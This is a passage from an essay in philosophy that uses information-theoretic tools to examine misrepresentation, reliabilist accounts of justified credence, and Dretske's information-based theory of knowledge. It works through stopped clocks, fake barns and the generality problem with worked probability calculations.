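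A deeper difficulty is that the repair compares p(t|b) with the credence that state b represents, so it assumes we already know what each state means. But what makes a state of the observer's brain a 90% credence that the laces are untied, rather than a 90% credence that they are tied? If we swap the labels, the calibration error disappears and the observer counts as an excellent judge of whether the laces are tied. The mutual information is the same under either labelling, so it can't determine which is right. We need an account of meaning that allows a state to be wrong about the world, and philosophers call the task of finding one the problem of misrepresentation.

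In 2001 the psychologist Marius Usher proposed, roughly, that a mental state represents the kind of thing with which it has the strongest statistical connection. The strength of the connection between a state and a fact is the value that the pair has in the formula for mutual information, before weighting by the pair's probability. For a positive test result, this is about +4.28 bits for illness and −0.03 bits for health. A positive result therefore means illness, even though 98% of positive results are misrepresentations because they come from people who are not ill. This is an advantage over the cruder idea that a state means whatever usually accompanies it, which would make a positive result mean health.

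The philosopher Brian Skyrms took a related view in *Signals* (2010), where the informational content of a signal is how it changes the probabilities of all the possible states of the world. A signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other. A false positive misinforms because it raises a healthy person's probability of illness from 0.1% to 1.9%.

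On either theory, the inverted observer does little wrong. The state we have been calling the belief that the laces are untied occurs nine times out of ten when they are tied. On Usher's account it therefore means "tied", and on Skyrms's it moves the probabilities in the right direction 90% of the time. The observer would then be right about the laces and only express the belief in an odd way.

That might be the best description of an isolated light on a panel, but it poorly describes someone who kneels to tie laces that are already tied and then trips over loose ones. The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains the difference by how a sign is used. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers take cover. Taking cover helps them only if there is danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. By this standard the observer's state is a belief that the laces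 are untied, because kneeling to tie them makes sense only if they are, and the belief is false nine times in ten. The drawback is that the account now depends on what a state is for, which the probabilities do not determine.

### Reliabilism for credences

If use does settle what each state means, then decoding correctly is just being calibrated. The person who gives everybody a 0.1% chance of illness is perfectly calibrated but has no information to decode. Reliabilists have reached the same problem from a different starting point. Tang's *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (2016) starts from the fact that credences are generally neither true nor false. Rain does not make a 70% credence in rain true, so a process that produces credences has no truth ratio.

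Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* (2015), considers two replacements. One is closeness to the truth, for example the average Brier score. The other is calibration. With all-or-nothing beliefs, Dunn argues, the two go together, since a process that yields more truths also better deserves the confidence that goes with belief. With credences they come apart, and he uses birdwatching to argue for calibration:

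| Process | Credence it produces | How often the bird is there | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue patch in a tree, so a blue jay | 0.95 | 95% | 0.0475 |
| Red patch in a tree, so a cardinal | 0.7 | 70% | 0.21 |
| Blue patch in a tree, so a blue jay, held too cautiously | 0.6 | 95% | 0.17 |

The cautious blue-jay spotter has a better Brier score than the cardinal spotter, so if closeness to the truth justified a credence, the cautious credence would be more justified. Dunn finds this absurd, because the cardinal spotter could not have chosen a better credence on the evidence of a red patch (berries are red too), while the cautious spotter could have chosen a better one on the evidence of a blue patch. The decomposition supports him, since all of the cardinal spotter's 0.21 is uncertainty that a red patch leaves open, whereas 0.1225 of the cautious spotter's 0.17 is calibration error.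 If justification depends on how well someone handles the evidence they have, only the calibration error counts against them.

The standard objection is that calibration is too easy to achieve. According to Dunn, Goldman considered a calibration theory in 1986 and rejected it for this reason. If 70% of the propositions on which someone has an opinion are true, that person can become perfectly calibrated by giving every one of them a credence of 0.7, but these credences carry no information about which propositions are true. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about assigning 50% to every yes-or-no question, which he calls "the cheater's way out".

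Dunn replies that a process must be calibrated across nearby possible situations as well as the actual ones. If 70% of someone's opinions concern truths only by chance, small changes in what they have opinions about would break the match, so the process is not reliable. This requirement rules out flukes, but not processes that merely match stable frequencies. In another of his examples, 70 out of 100 patients with swollen fingers have a broken finger. One process gives every patient a credence of 0.7. A second also asks about pain. It gives 0.9 to the 50 patients with a lot of pain, 45 of whom have a fracture, and 0.5 to the other 50, 25 of whom have one. Dunn accepts that both processes are perfectly reliable if all these frequencies are stable, but the second has about 0.147 bits of information about which patients have fractures and the first has none. The person who gives everybody a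 0.1% chance of having the disease also passes Dunn's test, since the disease's prevalence is not a fluke.

One might at least require people to use the evidence they have. Pettigrew, in *What is justified credence?* (2018), describes how Tang arrives at such a requirement. Someone draws ball number 73 from an urn in which half the balls are white. They can see that the ball is white, but they base a credence of 0.5 that it is white on its number alone. This credence matches the frequency for the evidence it is based on. Tang adds that it must also match the frequency given any fuller evidence the person has, and here it does not.

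Pettigrew thinks Tang's rule draws arbitrary distinctions. Suppose two people know that a die is fair, and for that reason alone each has a credence of 0.5 that it landed on an even number. One has heard that it shows a 2 or a 3. The other has heard separately that it shows less than 4 and that it shows more than 1, which amounts to the same information. Only the second person fails Tang's rule, because "less than 4" on its own would make the probability one third. Pettigrew prefers to distinguish between a credence that is justified by the evidence the person actually based it on and one that is justified by all the evidence the person has. If a doctor has read a patient's positive result but still gives the patient the ordinary 0.1% chance of having the disease, that credence is justified in the first sense but not in the second, which would require 1.9%.

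Pettigrew argues that, with such adjustments, Dunn's theory and Tang's give the same verdicts. Both count a credence as justified when it is close to the objective probability of the proposition, given that the person has the evidence in question. But he thinks neither theory explains why anybody should want credences like that, since a credence could match many other quantities, such as the share of people with the same evidence who hold the same opinion. He also doesn't think calibration is valuable in itself, because a person with credences of 0.99 in a truth and 0.01 in its negation is certain to be miscalibrated on that pair, while a person who gives both 0.5 is certain to be calibrated.

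His alternative begins with accuracy. A credence is better the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true and to 0 if it is false, and it is justified if no other credence would have a noticeably higher expected accuracy on the same evidence. For any continuous and strictly proper measure of accuracy, the best credence is again the objective probability given the evidence. So the same credences are justified under all three theories, but for a different reason under his. This is what the decomposition would lead us to expect, because once the evidence is fixed, so are the entropy of the target and the information available, and the believer can reduce the expected loss only by reducing the calibration error.

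The choice between the two measures still matters when we compare people whose evidence differs. Lam's *Calibrated probabilities and the epistemology of disagreement* uses each measure to define when two people are equally reliable, and so count as peers who should take each other's disagreement seriously. If reliability is measured by calibration, peers are easy to find, and giving a peer's opinion equal weight generally makes a person less reliable than keeping their own. We would expect this if someone who always says 50% can be an expert's peer.

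Pettigrew's account of justification also treats a person who has not looked at a test result as blameless. For someone who knows only the prevalence, the most accurate credence that a stranger is ill is 0.1%. After reading a positive result, the same person is justified in a credence of 1.9%, but is no more justified than before. Reading the results improves expected accuracy by an average of 0.0042 bits per person tested. A credence can therefore be fully justified without any mutual information, and a processor having plenty of mutual information doesn't guarantee that any of its credences are justified.

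Reliabilists can also appeal to a process's power, meaning its capacity to generate a lot of true beliefs. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2020) argue in *Why No True Reliabilist Should Endorse Reliabilism* that people are drawn to reliabilism because they think true belief is good and worth promoting, and that reliabilists value powerful processes for the same reason. But counting true beliefs still favours the person who never looks. In a population of 100,000, that person has 99,900 true beliefs about who is ill, while the person who believes every test result has 95,004. The test has an advantage only if we care about which people the beliefs are right about. It picks out 5,094 people for a closer examination, including 99 of the 100 who are ill.

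## The stopped clock: Dretske's theory of knowledge

Someone glances at a clock that shows half past six and believes it. The belief is true, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The person has as good a reason for the belief as people usually have for beliefs about the time, yet hardly anyone would say they knew it was half past six. Bertrand Russell used a similar example before Gettier's paper appeared.

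The day has 1,440 minutes, and the stopped clock shows the same time throughout. A working clock with an ordinary dial narrows the possibilities to two, one in the morning and one in the evening, so it removes 9.49 of the 10.49 bits of uncertainty about the time. The stopped clock, like the lottery player's winning guess, removes none even when a lucky glance gives the right time, because the probability that it is half past six (morning or evening) is 1/720 with or without the reading.

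But this depends on an ensemble containing only this clock in its present state. Suppose instead that we consider glances at clocks in general, and that one clock in a thousand has stopped. A reading of half past six then makes it about 99.9% likely that it is half past six, and the readings remove 9.47 bits of uncertainty, almost as many as if every clock worked. This ensemble is more natural from the person's point of view, since a single glance can't distinguish a stopped clock from a running one. Mutual information doesn't determine which ensemble to use in deciding whether this person knew the time. For that we need an account of what a single signal conveys under the conditions that actually hold.

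### From amounts of information to content

The philosopher Fred Dretske offered such an account in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, explains that Shannon's quantities are not enough because they are averages, and the content of a signal cannot be averaged. For example, if one message is that a grandmother has had a stroke and another is that a daughter is getting married, we can average the number of bits in the two messages but not their content.

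The number of bits in a single message does not determine its content. Adams, in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, describes a company that chooses Susan from eight equally likely candidates, which generates 3 bits of information. If a clerk then writes "Tony" on the employment forms by mistake, that also generates 3 bits, but none of them are about who got the job.

Dretske kept Shannon's idea that information requires one thing to depend on another, and added that the dependence must be lawful. Suppose that one person happens to dial a number whenever a stranger dials another. If this is pure coincidence, the ringing of the stranger's friend's phone carries no information about the first person's call. With this in mind, he defined the content of a signal as follows. A signal r carries the information that s is F (where s is some object and F some property) if and only if

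P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. If a chess player learns that an opponent's knight is not on one square, this carries the information that it is on another only if the player already knows that the knight could not have gone anywhere else.

The definition avoids several difficulties with mutual information. It applies to single signals and gives them a content that we can state in a sentence. It also has a direction. If a medical test never gives a false positive but misses half the people who are ill, a positive result carries the information that someone is ill, but the illness does not carry the information that the result is positive. And a signal can carry the information that s is F only if s is F (at least when there are finitely many possibilities, so that nothing with a probability of 1 can fail to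 happen). A signal usually has many contents. For example, one that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle.

Dretske then defined knowledge, or at least the kind that comes from perception. A person knows that s is F if the information that s is F causes or sustains their belief that s is F. Information causes a belief when the features of the signal that carry the information produce the belief. Suppose a friend has agreed to announce herself with three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. You know that she has arrived if this pattern leads you to believe it, but not if you would have believed it after any knock.

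Dretske does not require the believer to be reliable in general. He imagines a gullible person who would believe anyone who said there were three elephants in your backyard. This person's beliefs about elephants may be a poor guide to where elephants are. But when the person sees the elephants, the information that they are there causes the belief, so the belief is knowledge.

Dretske's theory also doesn't require a knower to have reasons. He thought that someone who sees a half-full wine bottle in good light needs no argument to know there is wine left in it, and he wanted to allow that a frog or a dog can know things.

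Dretske's theory rules out Gettier cases because a person can be justified in believing something false, but cannot have the information that it is true. Gettier's Smith had good grounds for believing that Jones would get the job, but he didn't have the information that Jones would, because Smith got the job himself. Smith also concluded, correctly, that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket. That belief wasn't based on information either, since his evidence would have been the same if his own pocket had held nine.

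The always-mistaken observer of shoelaces also knows nothing about them, despite supplying a full bit. The light carries the information that the laces are tied, but it causes the belief that they are untied. This verdict assumes that we can say what the observer's state means, which Dretske explains through learning. When a child learns what a bird is, a structure develops in the child's brain that responds to the information that something is a bird. The structure gets its meaning from this period, when it developed to carry that information and did carry it. If an aeroplane later triggers the structure, the child falsely believes that the aeroplane is a bird.

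### Why the probability has to be 1

Requiring a probability of 1 is severe, and Dretske's first argument for it is about conjunctions. Suppose 0.9 were enough, and a signal gave each of two independent facts a probability of 0.91. The probability that both hold would be only about 0.83. The signal would then carry the information that the first is true and that the second is true, but not that both are.

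Copying leads to a similar problem. According to Dretske's xerox principle, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. He argues that information could not flow without this principle. Suppose a message is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" and passes through a chain of relays, each of which correctly repeats what it received 95% of the time.

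| Number of relays | Chance that the final message matches the original | Mutual information with the original, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.714 |
| 2 | 90.5% | 0.547 |
| 3 | 86.5% | 0.428 |
| 10 | 67% | 0.090 |
| 20 | 56% | 0.011 |

With a threshold of 0.9, each relay carries the information about what the previous one sent, but from the third relay onwards, the message no longer carries the information about the content of the original.

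This gradual loss is normal for mutual information. The data processing inequality allows information about the original to shrink along such a chain, even to zero, but never to grow. Suppose someone records two coin tosses and someone else copies down only the second. The copy has 1 bit of mutual information with the record, and the record has 1 bit with the first toss, but the copy has none with the first toss. Positive mutual information between neighbouring links therefore doesn't guarantee any between the two ends. Requiring a probability of 1 at each link prevents this loss, because if C guarantees B and B guarantees A, then C guarantees A, however long the chain. The copied toss doesn't meet that requirement, since it doesn't guarantee what the full record contains.

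Finally, Dretske argues that any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the link between information and knowledge. Suppose someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. Nobody can know that the ball is red just from knowing what was in the bag. A higher probability doesn't help. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing, but before the draw nobody knows that their own ticket will lose.

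This is the most persuasive of the three arguments because it appeals directly to what we would call knowledge. The other two assume that information should not be lost when it is combined or copied, an assumption Dretske's critics easily rejected.

### Real signals and fixed conditions

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Dretske's summary of the theory in 1983 with a set of commentaries. Among them, Rundle's *The sufficiency of information-caused belief for knowledge* discusses whether the theory is sufficient, and Harman's *Knowledge and the relativity of information* discusses its dependence on background. In *Probability and information*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes objects to the requirement of a probability of 1 because real signals almost never meet it. Geiger counters always miss some particles and register others that are not there, but it would be absurd to conclude that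 experiments with them convey no information. Similarly, if a lawyer's office tells a caller that the lawyer flew into New York yesterday and is due in Washington tomorrow, the caller learns something about where the lawyer is without becoming certain of the location.

Suppes also accepted the consequences that Dretske wanted to avoid. A conjunction can be less certain than its parts, which is an ordinary fact about probability. People also expect information to decay as they copy it, and they allow for that.

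Dretske replied to worries of this kind that we always measure information against background conditions that we treat as fixed, which he calls channel conditions. The spring in a pressure gauge could weaken or break, and a prankster could tamper with the wires, but engineers do not count these possibilities as noise when they describe what a working gauge transmits. "If every logical possibility is deemed a possibility, then everything is noise," he writes. He compares ignoring them to calling a refrigerator empty although it contains air and dust. Epistemologists call the possibilities we set aside irrelevant alternatives, and Dretske gives them a probability of 0. A possibility that remains relevant can prevent knowledge even if it is unlikely. If Jimmy's identical twin might be the one coming through the door, you can't know by looking that it is Jimmy, even though the twin rarely comes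 home this early.

This deals with breakdowns, but Suppes meant a different kind of error. Since the eighteenth century, scientists have had a theory of small random errors that remain even when an instrument works perfectly, and whose causes nobody can identify and remove. Suppes concluded that someone who consults a pressure gauge can know at most what the gauge reads, not what the pressure is. Dretske could answer that the reading carries less precise information, for example that the pressure is within a certain range. That works if the errors have a maximum size, but in the usual model they follow a bell curve, which puts no limit on their size. A range of three standard errors on either side of the reading then has a probability of about 99.7% of containing the true pressure, and no finite range has a probability of 1.

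Channel conditions don't remove everyday sources of error either. Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information without Truth*, point out that children sometimes ring doorbells and run away. We might treat the wiring as fixed, but we can't reasonably treat the behaviour of every child in the neighbourhood as fixed. If one ring in fifty is a prank, then on Dretske's theory the sound of the bell carries the information that someone pressed the button, but not that there is a visitor. So on this theory, a person who hears the bell and opens the door to a visitor did not know that anyone was there. Dretske could accept this, but then people know much less than they think, which is a conclusion he wanted to avoid.

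Whether a clock carries information about the time depends on these conditions. If we treat it as fixed that the clock works, a running clock carries the information. A stopped clock does not, even if its reader assumes it works, because the condition has to actually hold. But suppose that half the clocks in a hotel have stopped. Someone who happens to look at a running one might then not know the time, because a stopped clock has become a relevant possibility. (Philosophers have mostly discussed this with the example of a real barn surrounded by fakes.) Dretske admits that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what counts as fixed, but argues that our ordinary concept of knowledge has the same element, so a theory of knowledge ought to reproduce it. This is a fair defence of the theory as a description of how we use the word "knowledge". It is less helpful if we hoped that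 information would settle the doubtful cases, because we have to decide which possibilities are relevant before we can calculate any probability.

### What the receiver already knows

The k in the definition, which stands for what the receiver already knows, caused a separate dispute. Dretske defines knowledge in terms of information, and information partly in terms of k, so the theory seems circular. He answered that we can remove k by applying the definition repeatedly. The chess player's knowledge that the other squares were occupied came from earlier signals, which may have depended on still earlier knowledge, and so on back to signals that needed none. A definition that refers to itself is harmless if this sequence ends.

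Scarantino comments in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that, as far as he knows, nobody has worked out the details. The chess example shows one difficulty. To work out where the knight is, the player must also know the general rule for how knights move. Dretske restricts his theory to perceptual knowledge of particular things, so it doesn't cover knowledge of rules, and applying the theory repeatedly can't eliminate that knowledge.

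Dretske's book also has a version without k, in which a law of nature or logic must guarantee that s is F, given the signal. Scarantino observes that this avoids the circularity but makes the theory even more demanding, because few useful correlations are laws. By 1988 Dretske required only that something explain why the correlation persists. Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin later dropped both k and probability. On their theory, as Scarantino and Piccinini describe it, a signal carries the information that s is F if the signal would not have occurred had s not been F. The stopped clock fails this test because it would have shown half past six whatever the time was.

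If we keep k, the same signal can inform one person and not another. Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, gives the example of Jenny, who has a characteristic knock. I learn from it that she has arrived, but if you have already seen her on the steps, it doesn't carry that information for you, because the probability that she had arrived was already 1 for you. This is slightly odd, since the knock would have informed you if you hadn't looked. But information is still not a matter of opinion. Dretske compares it to weight, which is an objective quantity even though it differs between the earth and the moon.

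Critics have also doubted that a belief caused by information is always knowledge. Jäger notes that a signal might trigger a neurological device that implants the right belief directly in someone's brain. The theory therefore has to exclude abnormal chains of causes, and it is hard to say which chains are abnormal. Lipson and Savitt argue that the theory would count as knowledge some strangely insulated beliefs that a journalist attributed to Ronald Reagan. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990) concludes that there seems to be no way to tighten the theory without bringing back some form of justification, which Dretske wanted information to replace.

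### Zebras and painted mules

Many philosophers accept that knowledge is *closed* under known entailment: roughly, if you know one thing, and know that it entails another, you also know the other, or can come to know it by deduction. Dretske had rejected this principle since 1970. Suppose a zoo visitor sees a zebra and knows that it is one. If it is a zebra, it is not a mule painted to look like one. But the visitor has done nothing to rule out a painted mule, and Dretske denied that the visitor knows it isn't one. He used the same reasoning against scepticism, arguing that people can know that they have hands without knowing that there is a material world, even though hands are material things.

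Jäger argues that Dretske's definition of information commits him to the principle he rejects. Let e be the fact that the animal is a zebra, and h the possibility that it is a painted mule. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The visitor's experience r carries the information that e, so P(e | r, k) = 1.
2. If e is true, h is false.
3. Therefore P(not-h | r, k) = 1.
4. Before looking, the visitor could not be certain that h was false, so P(not-h | k) < 1.
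5. Therefore r carries the information that the animal is not a painted mule.

Jäger extends the argument from information to knowledge. If the visitor deduces that the animal isn't a painted mule, the experience helps cause this new belief and carries the information that the belief is true. On Dretske's theory, that should be enough for knowledge. By the same reasoning, a glance at one's hand would carry the information that there is a material world, but Dretske had explicitly said that nothing carries that information. Jäger reports that Dretske considered the arguments on target but was fairly optimistic about repairing the theory.

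The treatment of channel conditions offers a way to repair it. If the absence of painted mules is one of the fixed conditions, then h has a probability of 0 before the visitor looks. Step 4 is then false, because the experience can carry the information that h is false only if the probability that h is false was less than 1 beforehand. Information therefore fails to be closed in just the cases where Dretske wanted it to fail, those where the signal presupposes the entailed fact.

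Bayes's rule shows that step 4 cannot be combined with step 1 in any case. A well-painted mule would look just like a zebra, so if the probability of a painted mule was above zero before the visitor looked, it is still above zero afterwards, and the probability of a zebra is less than 1. Dretske therefore has two consistent options. If he gives painted mules a probability of 0, the visitor knows that the animal is a zebra but has no information that it isn't a painted mule. If he gives them any higher probability, the visitor doesn't know that it is a zebra. The first option saves ordinary knowledge, but it conflicts with the common view, which Jäger shares, that we can always extend our knowledge by deduction.

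### Information without certainty or truth

Later theorists have generally given up the probability of 1. On Scarantino's theory, a signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state, relative to some body of background data. The amount is log₂ of the new probability divided by the old one, the same value for a single pair that we met in the formula for mutual information. He discusses a signal about a source with four equally likely states:

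| State | Probability before | Probability after | Change, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.07 | −1.84 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.80 | +1.68 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.07 | −1.84 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.06 | −2.06 |

Dretske would say only that this signal carries the information that the source is *probably* in state B. Skyrms would describe its content by the last column. Scarantino includes both the changes and the resulting probabilities, because a receiver wants to know both what the world is probably like and how much the signal has changed the probabilities.

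This theory easily accounts for Geiger counters, doorbells and the alarm calls of monkeys. It also replaces "what the receiver knows" with background data that nobody needs to know, which avoids the circularity. But Scarantino gives up defining knowledge in terms of information, and the stopped clock shows why he has to. Relative to the data an ordinary person has about clocks, the stopped clock's reading raises the probability that it is half past six from 1/720 to 99.9%, a change of about 9.5 bits. A running clock's reading would raise it by the same amount. The stopped clock's reading fails to carry information only if the background data include the fact that the clock has stopped.

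If a signal can carry information by raising a probability, it can carry information about something that isn't there. Dretske held that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Scarantino and Piccinini partly agree. A doorbell rung by a prankster does not carry the information *that* a visitor is at the door, but it does carry information *about* there being one, since it makes a visitor more likely. However, they add that words and other conventional signs can carry the information that something is so even when it is not. If someone tells you in a card game that your opponent has an ace, and the opponent has none, they have given you false information.

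The philosopher Luciano Floridi disagrees, and defines information as meaningful data that are true. He argues, as Scarantino and Piccinini report, that negating every statement in a chemistry manuscript would destroy the information in it, which would not happen if falsehoods counted as information. They reply that the original information would be lost, but false information of less value would replace it. They add that psychologists and computer scientists routinely speak of processing information without asking whether it is true. Much of this dispute is about how to use the word "information", and neither side thinks that a person can know something false.

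Dretske and Floridi differ more substantially when the content is true. Dretske holds that the person who reads the stopped clock has neither information about the time nor knowledge of it. Floridi (2010), in *Semantic information and the network theory of account*, says that the person is informed of the time but does not know it. Floridi's definition requires the content to be true but not to depend on the facts, so someone can get information by luck, though not knowledge.

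Floridi doesn't think adding dependence would be enough. He imagines an oracle who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a magic coin that always lands heads when the answer is yes and tails when it is no. A scribe writes down the answers, which would have been different if the facts had been. According to Floridi, the scribe is informed that Germany is in Europe but does not know it, because each answer stands alone and nothing explains why it is true. To become knowledge, a piece of information must belong to a network of questions and answers that correctly accounts for it. By Dretske's definition the scribe does know, provided that some regularity really connects the coin to the facts. Dretske could add that a dog can see that its bowl is full without being able to account for it, and Floridi's requirement would make it hard to say the dog knows this.

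## The barn among façades: reliable in which situations?

The hotel with its stopped clocks is a variant of a better-known case. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) describes Henry, who is driving through the countryside and naming things for his son. Henry sees a real barn and calls it a barn. He has excellent eyesight and enough time to look, and most people would say he knows that it is a barn. But suppose the district he has just entered is full of papier-mâché barn fronts, which look exactly like barns from the road. Henry hasn't come across any of them yet, but he would have mistaken any of them for a barn. Goldman expected that readers who learned this would no longer want to say that Henry knows. *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments* (Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2014) reports that Goldman later credited the idea to the philosopher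 Carl Ginet.

The case was awkward for Goldman's own causal theory of knowledge, because the barn causes Henry's belief in the ordinary way whether or not there are fronts nearby. Goldman therefore stopped requiring a causal connection with the fact and required an ability to discriminate instead. On the new theory, Henry knows only if he could tell his actual situation apart from every relevant situation in which the thing he sees is not a barn. Someone could have put up a fake barn anywhere, but the fronts nearby make that possibility relevant.

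Goldman did not say exactly when a possibility becomes relevant. He asked whether the possibility of a façade would be relevant if the only façades were in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there and was now gone. He was inclined to think that the meaning of "know" leaves this open, and suggested that the more probable an alternative is in the circumstances, the more likely speakers are to take it seriously.

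### Counting barns

If probability affects which alternatives matter, we might be able to calculate whether Henry knows. Goldman gives no numbers, but suppose the district contains one barn and nine fronts that look like barns. Henry believes that each is a barn, so one belief in ten is true. The uncertainty about whether such an object is a barn is 0.469 bits, and his belief removes none of it because it is always the same, so I(B;T) = 0. The Informational Turn's *Dretske's Account of Knowledge Against Some Epistemological Cases* applies Dretske's theory to these numbers. Given how the object looks, the probability that it is a barn is 1/10. Dretske requires a probability of 1, so Henry doesn't have the information that it is a barn.

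Now consider a longer drive with 1,000 roadside scenes: 500 barns, the same nine fronts and 491 empty fields. Henry believes that he sees a barn 509 times and is right 500 times. Beforehand, the uncertainty about whether a scene contains a barn is 1 bit. When Henry believes there is no barn, no uncertainty remains. When he believes there is one, the chance of a mistake is 9/509, which leaves 0.128 bits. So

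I(B;T) = 1 − 0.509 × 0.128 ≈ 0.935 bits.

Henry's eyes, his brain and the barn are the same in both calculations. When he looks at the real barn, the pointwise mutual information between his belief and the fact is log₂(0.1/0.1) = 0 bits among the barn-like objects and log₂(0.982/0.5) ≈ 0.97 bits on the longer drive.

The mutual information is zero partly because of the fronts and partly because we counted only barn-like objects. If we instead count 1,000 scenes inside the district, and 990 of them are empty fields, Henry's beliefs carry some information again, because he can still tell a field from something that looks like a barn.

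| Situations counted | Uncertainty about barns, in bits | Mutual information, in bits | "Barn" beliefs that are true | All beliefs that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten barn-like objects in the district | 0.469 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 scenes in the district (1 barn, 9 fronts, 990 fields) | 0.0114 | 0.0067 | 10% | 99.1% |
| 1,000 scenes on a longer drive (500 barns, 9 fronts, 491 fields) | 1 | 0.935 | 98.2% | 99.1% |
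| Repeated looks at the one real barn | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Another of Goldman's examples shows that leaving out the empty fields can also cause problems. Oscar sees a dachshund and believes that it is a dog. Wolves also visit this field, and Oscar would mistake a wolf for a dog. Goldman thinks Oscar still knows that the dachshund is a dog, because a wolf would look to him like a quite different breed. Suppose that half the animals Oscar sees here are dachshunds and half are wolves. He believes "dog" every time, so his beliefs carry no information about which animals are dogs, just as Henry's carry none about the ten barn-like objects. We could follow Goldman and count only the animals that look to Oscar like dachshunds. Then all his beliefs are true, but the mutual information is still zero, because every animal we count is a dog. To get a positive figure, we have to add scenes in which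 Oscar would not believe he saw a dog, such as a field of sheep, although these seem irrelevant to whether he knows that the dachshund is a dog.

### The generality problem

Reliabilists have the same difficulty with truth ratios. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. Only a type of process has a truth ratio, and Smith's process belongs to many types. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, of classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of naming the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). Some of these types usually lead to true beliefs and others usually don't. Until reliabilists say which type matters, their theory does not imply whether Smith's belief is justified.

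Conee and Feldman think a solution must meet three conditions. It must rest on a principle, because otherwise anyone can pick a type for each case that fits the verdict they already favour. They compare this to saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins each race, without saying what makes a horse suitable. The principle must also lead to defensible verdicts and keep to the spirit of reliabilism. A theory that recognised just two types of process, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", might give good verdicts, but it would fail the third condition because those verdicts would depend on the notion of adequate evidence rather than on reliability. After reviewing the proposals of the time, they judged the prospects of a solution "worse than bleak".

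They treat the choice of a type as separate from the choice of situations in which to measure its reliability. Strictly speaking, the barn case concerns the situations, since Henry looks at things in the same way wherever he is. But several of their own types mention the surroundings, and "recognising barns from the road in a district full of fronts" is as good a type as "naming a tree behind a solid obstruction". To calculate mutual information, we have to make both choices at once, because we can't write down a single set of joint probabilities for beliefs and facts until we have decided which acts of looking to group together and where they take place. The mutual information figures in the table depend on these choices, so the generality problem applies to them too.

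We also have to decide which period to measure reliability over. The philosopher Matthew Frise points out that weather forecasts have improved, so believing the forecast is a more reliable process now than it was twenty years ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reliabilists have paid little attention to this question.

### Evidence, statistics and algorithms

Juan Comesaña proposes identifying the type by the belief's content and the evidence it is based on. *Solving the Current Generality Problem* quotes his formula, which says a belief is well founded if "the type producing a belief that *p* based on evidence *E*" is reliable. This type sensibly includes the shape of the maple leaf and leaves out the colour of Smith's socks. Comesaña also argues that reliabilists are entitled to use the idea of basing a belief on evidence, because every theory has to distinguish people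 who believe something because of their evidence from people who have the evidence but believe it for some other reason.

*Solving the Current Generality Problem* objects that these types are too specific. Conee and Feldman had already shown a problem with narrow types. If all beliefs of a type have the same content, and that content is a necessary truth, the type cannot produce a false belief. Someone who believed a mathematical theorem because of a horoscope would then be using a perfectly reliable process. Comesaña's formula also leaves Henry's case undecided. He bases his belief that the object is a barn on its looking like one, and beliefs of that type are true one time in ten in the district and 500 times in 509 on the longer drive.

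James Beebe's proposal is more statistical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Beebe starts with all the beliefs that come from the same information-processing procedure. If this class can be divided into parts with different proportions of true beliefs, it is too broad. The right type is the broadest class that contains the belief in question and cannot be divided in this way.

We can try this on the longer drive, assuming one of the 500 barns stands in the district with the nine façades. Of Henry's 509 "barn" beliefs, 98.2% are true. If we divide them by place, all 499 outside the district are true, but only one of the ten inside it is. Henry's belief about the real barn in the district therefore belongs to an unreliable type, which fits Goldman's verdict. But if we also divide the ten by the exact spot where each object stands, that barn is in a class of its own, with a truth ratio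 of 100%. The average uncertainty about whether a "barn" belief is true falls from 0.128 bits to 0.009 with the first division, and to zero with the second.

Dutant and Olsson argue more generally that Beebe's rule either fails to pick out a single type or makes reliability the same thing as truth. Beebe might allow only divisions that correspond to some difference in how the mind processes its input. That would rule out dividing by the exact spot, but also by district, because Henry's visual system works the same way on both sides of the boundary.

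Jack Lyons's 2019 proposal comes closest to the idea of a processor of evidence. Lyons identifies a process by the algorithms the mind runs and the values of any psychological variables that affect them in a lawlike way. Smith's process would then be something like recognising objects from a certain sort of pattern on the retina, in a certain light and with her attention spread in a certain way.

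Conee and Feldman used the following case against an earlier theory. Smith and Jones both look at an elm leaf, whose edge has a number of tiny notches found only on elms. Smith recognizes the tree as an elm from knowing what elms look like. Jones counts the notches, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. The two processes are equally reliable if we consider only what Smith and Jones saw and came to believe, but Lyons can distinguish them by their algorithms.

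But Jones's algorithm is always right if we apply it only to leaves with 54 notches. To show that it is numerology, we have to apply it to other leaves, and how often it goes wrong depends on which leaves we choose. Testing it by mutual information also requires us to vary the input, because a fixed algorithm with a constant input has a constant output, which carries no information about anything. So we have to decide how often each input occurs.

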